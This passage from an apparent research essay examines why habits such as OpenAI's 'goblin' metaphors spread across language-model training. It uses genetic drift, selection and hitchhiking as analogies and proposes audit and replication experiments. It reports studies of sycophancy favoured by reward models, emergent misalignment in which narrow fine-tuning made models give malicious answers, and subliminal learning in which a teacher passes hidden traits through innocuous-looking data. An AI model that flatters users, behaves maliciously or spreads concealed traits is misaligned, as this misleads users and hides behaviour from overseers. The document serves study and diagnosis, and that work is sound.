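OpenAI doesn't say how often goblins appeared. A rise of 175 per cent could be from one response in 10,000 to nearly three, or from one in 100 to nearly three. The Nerdy figures show that the rate elsewhere was at most 1.3 per cent when OpenAI measured it, because the rate under Nerdy cannot exceed 100 per cent if each response counts at most once. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the share of responses with a habit, the number of responses examined, and how often the habit was inappropriate in context. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can calculate how large a change drift alone would have produced.

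The 76.2 per cent figure is the share of datasets in which goblins had an advantage, and it doesn't give the size of that advantage or its uncertainty. It implies at least 21 datasets, because no smaller number yields that percentage. If there were exactly 21, the reward favoured goblins in 16. A reward with no preference would favour them in 16 or more only about 1.3 per cent of the time, provided the datasets were independent. OpenAI also picked out this reward after looking at others, which makes a chance match more likely. But it had already traced the goblins to the Nerdy personality by a different method, and chance is a poor explanation for the agreement between the two results.

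More importantly, OpenAI describes comparing existing outputs but doesn't mention rewriting them. It says it gave "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but the comparison would have looked much the same if the reward had favoured playful answers in general and playful answers often contained goblins. Scoring the same answers with the creatures removed would have distinguished the two explanations.

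The account also doesn't include a training run that left out the Nerdy reward and kept everything else the same. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, a later fall in goblin mentions would not show how much each change contributed. The evidence for selection is still strong, since the reward favoured the trait, which was concentrated where the reward applied and grew during training with that reward. But we don't know how much of the spread in later models came from the reward and how much from the reused data.

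### Flattery and overused words

Researchers have measured reward most thoroughly for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a previous answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

They then tested whether these gaps predict behaviour. A separate model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose the best. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor, although the reward favoured correction on most prompts. An audit therefore needs the size of each gap as well as a count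 of prompts. It also needs p(1 − p), because a reward can change little where the model already gives the same kind of answer almost every time.

Overused words are closer to the goblin example, and the evidence about them is weaker. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The later version used the adjective "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, up from 0.6. They then showed raters pairs of scientific abstracts, matched for length, in which one contained many more of the words whose use had increased. Raters chose that one 52.4 per cent of the time.

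If training kept answers at the same odds as raters chose them, this preference would amount to a selection coefficient of about 10 per cent, enough to decide the outcome in any large population. But that advantage belongs to a group of words together, so a single word would usually have much less. Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, using a test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. However, each person rated up to 20 pairs, and the regression that allows for this implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4 per cent only 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

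When the richer abstract contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and suggest that the word may have stood out to raters and put them off. The people whose preferences trained Llama may not have reacted that way. An audit that recruits new graders can therefore find that a word was penalised when it was actually rewarded, if the training took place before the word became notorious.

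### When an audit finds nothing

An audit can only cover the rewards and settings that the auditor still has. Developers replace reward models and discard old data, and an earlier reward model may have favored the trait. Broad checks can also miss a habit that a targeted check would catch. Wu and colleagues recall that in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o excessively validating, which standard evaluations and preference signals had failed to reveal.

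A reward can make a habit more common even when answers with the habit score the same as or worse than other answers on average. Suppose every answer without a goblin scores 0, while 90 per cent of those with a goblin score −0.5 and the other 10 per cent score 3. The goblin answers average −0.15. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, gentle training with β = 0.1 lowers the odds of a goblin by about 1 per cent, as the average suggests. With β = 1, the few very high scores outweigh the many low ones, and the odds rise to about 2.6 times what they were. An auditor should therefore compare the full distribution of scores, especially the highest ones.

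An audit can also miss small preferences. With 1,000 independent human comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the audit could easily miss a preference of 52 to 48, an advantage of about 8 per cent. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 per cent would take around 16 million comparisons. Reward models give repeatable scores, so an audit that scores rewritten pairs needs far fewer comparisons, but imperfect rewrites still limit how small a preference it can detect.

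A null result is more useful when reported as an upper limit on the selection coefficient, with that limit multiplied by the effective population size. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, for example, an effective size of 100 would mean that chance largely determined whether the habit spread, but an effective size of 100,000 would leave open whether chance or selection did.

A precise null result rules out different causes depending on the comparison. If removing the goblin from an answer leaves its score unchanged, but the original goblin answers still scored higher than the rest, the habit was probably hitchhiking. If both comparisons show no difference, neither selection nor hitchhiking can explain the spread within the settings tested. Transmission bias, self-reinforcement, drift and transfer from a setting the audit did not cover all remain possible.

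## Checking whether the trait was carried along or favoured by copying

A habit can spread through hitchhiking or transmission bias even if it was never rewarded for its own sake. Investigators can therefore easily mistake either one for drift when a reward audit finds no preference for the habit.

### Hitchhiking genes and spandrels

In 1974 the biologist John Maynard Smith and the mathematician John Haigh worked out how a favourable mutation affects nearby neutral variants. The mutation first appears on a single chromosome, which already has its own variants. Its carriers leave more offspring, who inherit the neighbouring DNA along with the mutation, so a neutral variant can spread from one chromosome to most of the population. Recombination, the exchange of DNA between paired chromosomes, separates the mutation from the variants around it. As *Genetic Hitchhiking under Heterogeneous Spatial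 Selection Pressures* explains, this limits the effect to a short distance from the mutation.

That distance depends on the ratio of the recombination rate, r, to the mutation's advantage, s. In a population of N with one copy of each gene, the share that still has the mutation's original neighbour once the mutation has spread is roughly N^(−r/s). With N = 10,000 and s = 1 per cent, the share is 91 per cent if recombination separates the two once in 10,000 generations, 40 per cent if it does so once in 1,000, and practically zero if it does so once in 100.

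Harmful variants can hitchhike too. Some monkeyflowers at a copper mine have a gene that kills hybrid offspring. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* traces the spread of this gene to a neighbouring gene that selection favoured at the mine.

Hitchhiking removes variation faster than drift alone but does not change the average rate of neutral substitution. A favourable mutation is equally likely to arise on any chromosome, so a neutral variant with a frequency of 2 per cent has a 2 per cent chance of being linked to it, which is also the variant's chance of fixation under drift. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* describes this pattern in fruit flies, where regions with little recombination have less variation but differ from a related species by about as much as other regions do. Once a neutral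 variant is linked to a favourable mutation, however, it is expected to spread with it. In a model lineage, the link often exists in the data or the weights before training begins, so it is present again whenever developers repeat the run.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin described a different kind of by-product in 1979. When builders set a dome on four round arches, a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, remains between each pair of neighbouring arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architects had designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of making a similar mistake by explaining every trait as an adaptation, without asking whether it followed from how the body is built.

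Recombination can separate a hitchhiking gene from its neighbour, but spandrels cannot be removed while keeping the arches and the dome. Developers may face either situation. If goblins just happened to appear in the best answers, editing them out would separate them from the rewarded trait. If the model produces goblins and playfulness through the same internal feature, rewarding playfulness alone could still bring the goblins back.

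### Emergent misalignment and persona features

The clearest evidence that one update can change many behaviours comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code had no such effect, and neither did insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the flaws as well as on the flaws themselves.

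In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions for each field, with separate sets of correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and tested the fine-tuned models on 44 other prompts. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in a single field. The model became more malicious outside that field, although the grader scored only inaccuracy. This second experiment is the closer parallel to an unrewarded habit, because a score gives the model far less information than a written example does.

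To find the link, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong advice and strengthened or weakened each one individually. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it reduced malice in the fine-tuned models. They explain this in a way close to Anthropic's persona selection model, in which training on wrong advice strengthens the characters from pretraining who would give it. Those characters' other habits are then carried along.

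Later training could also reverse the change. Fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The fact that health advice undid the effects of insecure code suggests that the two have something in common inside the model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. In three of the models, they strengthened 50 randomly chosen features per model, which produced average misalignment rates of 0.2 per cent or less. But only a fifth of the features they had picked as likely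 causes produced misalignment, so a feature's rise during training is weak evidence that it caused the misalignment.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes personas. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after training on secure code. Comparing the insecure-code model only with the original GPT-4o would have exaggerated the effect of the insecure code. An investigator who suspects hitchhiking needs a control model with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

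### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can pass between models through training examples that show no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a reader can see that something is wrong with the examples. In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained words and trained a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. If developers chose a teacher for its mathematics and trained a student on its solutions, the student could acquire the teacher's other preferences in the same way.

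*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises the theory of why a student moves towards its teacher when both start from the same base model. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base by a small shift, Δ. Its outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student trained to match those outputs by reducing the squared error takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step and Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher if it moves at all, whatever the outputs are about.

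*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Removing the matching direction from trained students eliminated more than half of the trait. The researchers also found that a direction taken from one model family poorly predicted the numbers written by another, which fits earlier failures to transfer traits between unrelated models.

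A shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences under a range of settings and counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
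|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only these frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

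Researchers disagree about how much this matters for ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training, but only in a small model of 160 million parameters. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers under the system prompt used in training and in 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Testing a model under a different prompt could therefore miss most of the effect. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls through ten generations of number sequences and found that it decayed gradually. Without the usual prompt,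 the preference disappeared from the answers but remained detectable in the model's internal activity.

### Why Eicher's "neutral" value is a hitchhiker

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies Kimura's vocabulary to a population of simulated models, each with a set of beliefs. Every belief has an alignment signal, which affects the model's test score, and a true value, which represents the belief's effect on the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies. Eicher cites Kimura's 1983 book and calls the simulation "neutral" because true value affects reproduction only through its correlation (ρ) with the signal.

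If ρ is above zero, that exception gives true value an expected direction. Eicher draws both numbers from normal distributions with the same spread, so beliefs with signal a have an average true value of ρ × a. If selection raises the average signal by 0.4, it should raise the average true value by about 0.4 × ρ. The results fit this prediction. In 50 runs per setting, the final test score averaged about 0.4 at every correlation, while the final true value averaged −0.03 with no correlation and 0.40 with a perfect one. Under drift, true value would have stayed near its starting average of zero in both cases. True value spread as redness did among Sober's marbles, because it was correlated with something that selection acted on.

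Setting ρ to zero removes the expected direction of change in true value, but some hitchhiking remains. Each simulated model passes on its beliefs as a set, so a model with a high test score also spreads whatever true values it has. True value can then rise in one run and fall in another, which looks like drift even though the model spread because of its test score.

A trait can also become more common because its definition includes something that selection favours. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it has a positive signal and a negative true value. If signal and true value are uncorrelated, a quarter of beliefs should start out deceptive, but the final share averaged 34.7 per cent. Selection had favoured beliefs with positive signals, and about half of those had negative true values. An investigator who counted only goblins in high-scoring answers could see a similar rise even if goblins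 were neutral.

Eicher describes one set of results as "drift on a correlated proxy". This contradicts Kimura's sense of drift, which has no expected direction, because selection on a proxy gives an expected direction to everything correlated with it. Eicher does use the biological term "genetic linkage" for a later version of the simulation, in which beliefs with low signals spread alongside beliefs with high ones. The simulation represents beliefs as abstract numbers, so it cannot show how often any of this happens in real language models.

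### Breaking the tie

In a simulation, Eicher can break the tie by changing ρ. Developers of a real model can start by rewriting the training examples to remove the habit, then training again with the same reward. If the habit no longer appears, the examples were necessary for its spread. If it still spreads, the cause could be the reward, another trait that training favours, or traces of the habit left in the examples. Rewriting the examples is better than discarding them, because discarding every answer with a goblin would also remove many playful answers. To separate the effects of the data and the reward, developers can train the model four times, using the original and the rewritten data, each with and without the reward.

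Developers can also test whether the two traits share an internal feature by finding one connected with the trait that training favoured, such as playfulness, and suppressing it in the finished model. If goblins fall back to their earlier rate, and suppressing random features has no such effect, the two traits probably share that feature. A feature that simply represents goblins would not be suitable, because suppressing it would remove goblins whatever had caused them to spread. A negative result would be only weak evidence against a shared feature. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1 per cent by suppressing one feature, but suppressing the feature that had been best at causing misalignment in that model did not reliably remove it.

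Inoculation prompts can separate traits that always occur together in the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics problems, written entirely in capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

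The same method worked on emergent misalignment. When the training prompts included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples but showed much less broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt of similar length and wording that did not describe the unwanted behaviour had no such effect.

To test the goblin habit, a developer could add an instruction to be playful during training and remove it for testing. If that reduced goblins as well as playfulness, the habit was probably part of a playful persona. If only playfulness fell, the model had probably learned the two separately. A run with an unrelated instruction would show whether any extra text has the same effect. But an inoculated model may still have the trait. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment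 in models that behaved well without it.

When a habit survives rewriting, developers can test for the cause by training a student with a different base model on the same rewritten examples. If a student from another model family learns the habit just as strongly, the more likely cause is readable content that the rewriting missed. If only students with the teacher's base model learn it, subliminal learning is more likely. Given the results from Pythia and OLMo, developers should compare the size of the effect, because a weak effect in an unrelated model does not rule out subliminal learning.

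### Copying that has a direction

Hitchhiking needs something for training to favour. Transmission bias can spread a habit even if developers keep every output, because a learner never relies on its examples alone. Psychologists and linguists study this through iterated learning, in which each person or model learns from the outputs of the one before. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) gives the standard mathematical account. A learner sees data d and chooses a hypothesis h with probability

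p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h) × p(h)

where p(h) is the prior, the learner's expectation before seeing any data. The learner then produces data for the next one. If hypotheses already follow the prior, the data follow the distribution that the prior implies, and learning from those data gives back the prior. A long enough chain of such learners settles there whatever data it started with.

In a simple case, the prior has the same influence as k extra examples, of which a share q have the habit. If the real data contain N examples and a share x have the habit, the expected share in the next round is

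(N × x + k × q)/(N + k)

Suppose a model's prior has the same weight as 100 examples, 10 per cent of which mention goblins. If each round has 1,000 real examples, a goblin habit that starts at 2 per cent should rise to about 6.9 per cent after ten rounds, and one that starts at 50 per cent should fall to about 25 per cent. With 100,000 examples per round, the habit that starts at 2 per cent would reach only 2.1 per cent. The amount of data passed on therefore matters as well as the learner's biases, as *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* points out.

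Drift and the learner's prior both have more effect when each round has fewer examples, so they are hard to distinguish in a single run. In *Words as alleles*, Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths showed that a chain of Bayesian learners, each learning from the previous one's output, is mathematically equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model, with the prior acting like mutation. Linguists therefore have competing explanations for the loss of irregular forms. Learners may favour regular ones, but Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) point out that chance alone could explain why rare words become regular more quickly, because learners hear fewer examples of them.

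### Mutating programs with selection switched off

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested directly whether a language model changes text at random. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked it to modify the program, then to modify the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, regardless of how well it would perform, so no version had an advantage. They used 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs, which gave 150 chains.

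In 71 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs in 300 steps. Gurkan and colleagues also compared the programs' skeletons, which keep the structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right. The model's typical chain visited about ten skeletons. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143 skeletons and 270 programs from the same starting points. Each chain is a population of one, like Hintze's lineages, so unbiased mutation would have kept producing new programs, as the conventional method did.

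Over 30 repeats, asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 skeletons, while asking for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. Results also varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 producing as few as six programs in a chain and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning as many as 301, but the researchers ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt.

These results rule out random mutation as a description of most chains, but they are weaker evidence that the model was moving towards a preferred form. A model that makes only small changes will keep nearly the same skeleton whichever one it starts from, which would also explain the average of 1.7. Counting the different skeletons within a chain cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The experiment also left the model's weights unchanged, whereas transmission bias in a lineage works through training.

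Chains that start far apart and still converge give better evidence of a pull. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes loops in which one model draws a picture from a description and another describes the picture for the next round. According to Gurkan and colleagues, 700 of these chains ended in 12 dominant visual motifs.

### Starting from opposite frequencies

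Developers can apply the same idea to a verbal habit by preparing two versions of the first training set, with the habit in 10 per cent of answers in one and 90 per cent in the other, and then training a lineage from each in the same way. If the habit is one of two alternative phrasings, the possible causes should produce different average changes in its frequency.

| Cause | Starting at 10% | Starting at 90% |
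|---|---|---|
| Selection or hitchhiking in the habit's favour | Rises | Rises |
| Transmission bias towards an intermediate level | Rises | Falls |
| Self-reinforcement | Falls | Rises |
| Drift | No expected change | No expected change |

Transmission bias can also make the habit more common from both starting points if the model's prior strongly favours it. Developers should therefore repeat the test with the reward and all filters switched off, which removes selection and hitchhiking on traits that the reward or filters favoured. They should also leave out fresh human text, because it would pull both lineages towards the habit's frequency in that text.

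Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a similar test on two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They started each chain with either ordinary or artificially regular text, then trained for ten generations on the models' own output, returning to the original weights each time. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, the score in chains that began with ordinary text rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In chains that began with regular text, it fell from 0.52 to 0.33.

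The similar endpoints fit a shared bias in the models, but they don't rule out sampling loss. Drift steadily reduces the variety of phrases, so a measure that depends on variety could fall wherever it started. The frequency of one phrase is therefore a better measure for an opposite-start test than a general score for style or diversity.

If both lineages approach the same level, developers can repeat the test with a different base model. A different resting level would support the idea that the level depends on the model's prior. The same level would be harder to interpret, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may have similar priors.

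## Repeating the training to see whether the trait returns

Developers can test for drift more directly by repeating the same training with new random seeds. Drift has no expected direction, so the runs should scatter around an unchanged average. Selection, or any other cause that has a direction, should move most of the runs the same way.

### Buri's fruit flies

The geneticist Peter Buri published the classic demonstration of drift in 1956. He kept 105 populations of 16 fruit flies for 19 generations. Each population started with equal numbers of two variants of an eye-colour gene, and he picked the parents of each new generation at random. Many populations ended up with only one variant and the frequencies varied widely, but the average frequency of each variant across populations stayed close to 50 per cent (Welsh, 2011, *Evaluating the Effects of Genetic Drift and Natural Selection in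 Drosophila melanogaster*).

Variant frequencies in these fly populations drifted as fast as they would in ideal populations of 11.5 flies. At that size, the frequencies should have a standard deviation across populations of 10 percentage points after one generation and 38 after 19. Someone who had seen only one population, in which one variant took over, could easily have concluded that selection favoured it, but the other 104 populations made that explanation implausible.

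Selection produces more consistent results across repeats. Welsh describes flour beetle experiments in which a variant killed every beetle that inherited two copies. The variant's frequency fell steadily each time the experiment was repeated.

### Counting takeovers

A neutral variant's chance of fixation equals its starting frequency, so a neutral habit that starts at 10 per cent should take over in about one replicate in ten. The chance that it takes over in exactly nine of ten is

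10 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 = 0.000000009

Adding the chance of ten out of ten brings the total to about one in 110 million. If the habit instead had a 1 per cent advantage and the effective population size were 1,000, by Kimura's formula it would have an 86 per cent chance of taking over in each replicate, and so about a 60 per cent chance of taking over in at least nine of the ten.

Losses are much weaker evidence. A neutral habit that starts at 10 per cent disappears from all ten replicates 35 per cent of the time, so ten losses would not show that training selected against it.

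The run that prompted the investigation can't count as one of the ten runs. It attracted attention because the trait had spread, so it would show a rise whatever the cause.

Few model lineages last long enough for a neutral variant to take over, so developers must compare frequencies instead. Suppose a habit starts in 2 per cent of answers, chance typically moves that figure by 1.4 percentage points in a run, and ten replicates end at an average of 3 per cent. The standard error of that average is 1.4/√10, or 0.44 points, so the rise is 2.3 standard errors. The same rise in a single run would be well within the range of chance. Collecting 10,000 answers from each model would measure its frequency more precisely, but there would still be only ten replicates.

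### Seven traits passed from model to model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran many such repeats on language models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave each starting model one of seven traits, then trained each new model on the previous model's outputs. The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice, hopelessness, a superstitious belief in luck, sycophancy, pessimism about shares in the chip company NVIDIA, and misanthropy.

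The first model in each lineage, the seed model, got its trait from a small set of examples. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplifying the trait if its score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

In the supervised runs, each model learned from its predecessor's answers to requests for advice, usually starting again from the original weights. Most traits faded or stayed level. The belief in luck grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the belief fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant when each model learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

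Another set of runs used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate pretraining on web text. These runs covered three of the traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of the 270 runs amplified a trait: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the supervised settings, including ones that had amplified a trait, with ten new seeds each. In the luck example, none of the ten replicates amplified the trait. In one sycophancy setting, five of ten did. For hopelessness, eight of ten did, or six of ten when each model continued from its predecessor's weights. All these replicates used the original seed model. When Roe and colleagues retrained the seed model as well, none of the replicates in these four cases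 amplified the trait. The table gives the results for all the repeats.

| Trait | Amplified with the original seed model | Amplified with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the previous weights | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
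| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Drift could produce this kind of scatter when each model learns from so few examples. If half of a model's answers show a trait and each new model exactly copies the mix in 30 sampled answers, four cycles typically move the frequency by 18 percentage points. About one run in five would then end at least 15 points higher. Amplification was rarer than that in the document runs. However, some of those runs used larger samples or started with a weaker trait, and both make a large rise less likely.

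Traits tended to fade, which suggests a pull back towards the original model. In most runs, each new model started from weights that lacked the trait and had to learn it from scratch from a small sample. Models learned it more reliably from larger samples. Transmission bias would explain the fading better than drift, which should leave the trait's average level unchanged.

Ten replicates also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a quarter of all runs with the luck setting amplified the trait, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing no amplification in ten runs. For sycophancy, five runs out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 19 to 81 per cent.

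### When training prefers the latest model

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, then trained the latest model further on these pairs. In Qwen3-4B, luck and bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew. The growth occurred across a wide range of training settings.

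This setup favours the latest model's outputs by design. If those outputs mention luck more often than the original model's, the chosen answers contain more luck than the rejected ones, and training reinforces the difference. The label depends only on which model wrote the answer, so the trait spreads through its correlation with authorship, as in genetic hitchhiking. Mentions of luck also increased when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, presumably because that model still showed slightly less of the trait.

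Traits grew reliably only when preference training favored newer answers and each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, because each round of preference training then added to the last. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, traits mostly stayed level or faded, even with the preference for newer answers. Roe and colleagues report one exception, which combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs, but its growth stopped after the second cycle. Qwen3-4B showed no significant amplification when it trained continually on its own documents without any preference.

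Developers who repeatedly update a model on users' preferences could create similar conditions if users like a trait such as agreeableness. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many preference rounds build on one another. Their experiments used small data sets, single-turn prompts and two families of models, so commercial training may produce different results.

### Parallel change without a reward

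Hopelessness grew in eight of ten replicates although the answers were not scored for reward. Drift would normally give each replicate less than a 50 per cent chance of amplifying the trait, and even at 50 per cent, eight or more would do so only 5.5 per cent of the time. The outputs suggest a cause other than drift. Llama-3.3-70B repeated apologies in loops, while Qwen3-4B repeated single tokens or echoed the prompt. If training on its own text makes a model more repetitive, and the judge scores repeated apologies as hopeless, that training alone could raise the score.

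Similarly, one model reached almost the maximum score for luck with answers that were mostly repeated lucky emojis. Investigators should therefore read some of the outputs before they conclude from a rising score that a trait is growing.

Replicates can also change in the same way because they share an earlier chance event. All the replicates in which hopelessness grew had the same seed model as the original run. Roe and colleagues had looked for the smallest number of examples that would give a seed model a certain level of the trait, and the level was very sensitive to the number of examples. For hopelessness, 14 examples were enough to pass 5 per cent, 16 to pass 40 per cent, and 18 to pass 80 per cent. When the seed model was retrained with a new seed, it often didn't acquire the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify.

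One in 170 is therefore a poor estimate of how often an established trait grows. But the result shows that new seeds test only the stages that developers repeat. If goblins became common by chance in an early model, every rerun from that model will start with too many goblins.

The same problem arises if replicates share a training set. Suppose five of 100 sampled answers mention goblins, when the model's true rate would give two. Ten new models trained on that set will all tend to mention goblins more often, even if nothing favours goblins. Each replicate should therefore have its own sampled answers and its own training seed.

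Fully independent replicates can provide evidence against drift, but they cannot distinguish a rewarded trait from a hitchhiker. Barker and Thomson (2014), in *Selection at the Esterase-2 Locus of Drosophila buzzatii?*, followed two variants of an enzyme gene in ten cages of flies. One variant started at about 25 per cent in five cages and 75 per cent in the other five. It rose at first in all ten, which is strong evidence against drift.

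The variant levelled off at about 67 per cent in the five cages where it had started low. Barker and Thomson then started new cages from these populations and reset the variant's frequency to about 26 per cent. If selection acted directly on the gene, the variant should have risen again in all five. It rose in only one, and in the other four it stayed near 29 per cent for about 1,500 days. The flies in the new cages may have carried different combinations of neighbouring genes. Barker and Thomson concluded that selection was acting on a group of interacting genes, which may or may not include the enzyme gene.

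Developers can reset a habit by fine-tuning the finished model until the habit is only as common as it was before the original training, then repeat that training. If the habit grows again, either it has an advantage itself or it is still linked to something that has one. If it stays rare, its first rise may have depended on a link that the reset broke.

### Removing and shuffling the reward

To find out whether a reward caused the spread, developers need to change the reward and keep everything else the same. They can do this with three groups of runs, each with several seeds. The first group uses the original reward. The second leaves out the suspected part of the reward, such as the score for playfulness. In the third, they calculate the full reward but shuffle the scores among the answers to each prompt.

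Shuffling scores among answers to the same prompt keeps the size of the updates realistic. In GRPO, the group's average score and standard deviation stay the same, so the same advantages go to different answers. Shuffling scores between prompts would be a poorer control because it would create differences in groups where every answer had earned the same score, and the model would learn from prompts that originally provided no training signal.

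The causes should produce different average changes, assuming that each run begins at the same frequency.

| Cause | Original reward | Suspect part removed | All scores shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect part favours the trait or something tied to it | Rises | No rise | No rise |
| Another part of the reward does so | Rises | Rises | No rise |
| Self-reinforcement of an already common variant | Rises | Rises if the other rewards still separate good answers from bad | No rise |
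| A bias in copying or in the training procedure | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Drift | No expected change | No expected change | No expected change |

The shuffled runs are necessary because training on uninformative rewards can change a model in a consistent direction, as the experiments with random rewards showed. If goblins also became more common in those runs, the algorithm or the model's existing tendencies would be a better explanation than the reward. Several causes may also act together. If a habit rises by three points with the original reward and one point with shuffled scores, the reward probably caused only part of the rise.

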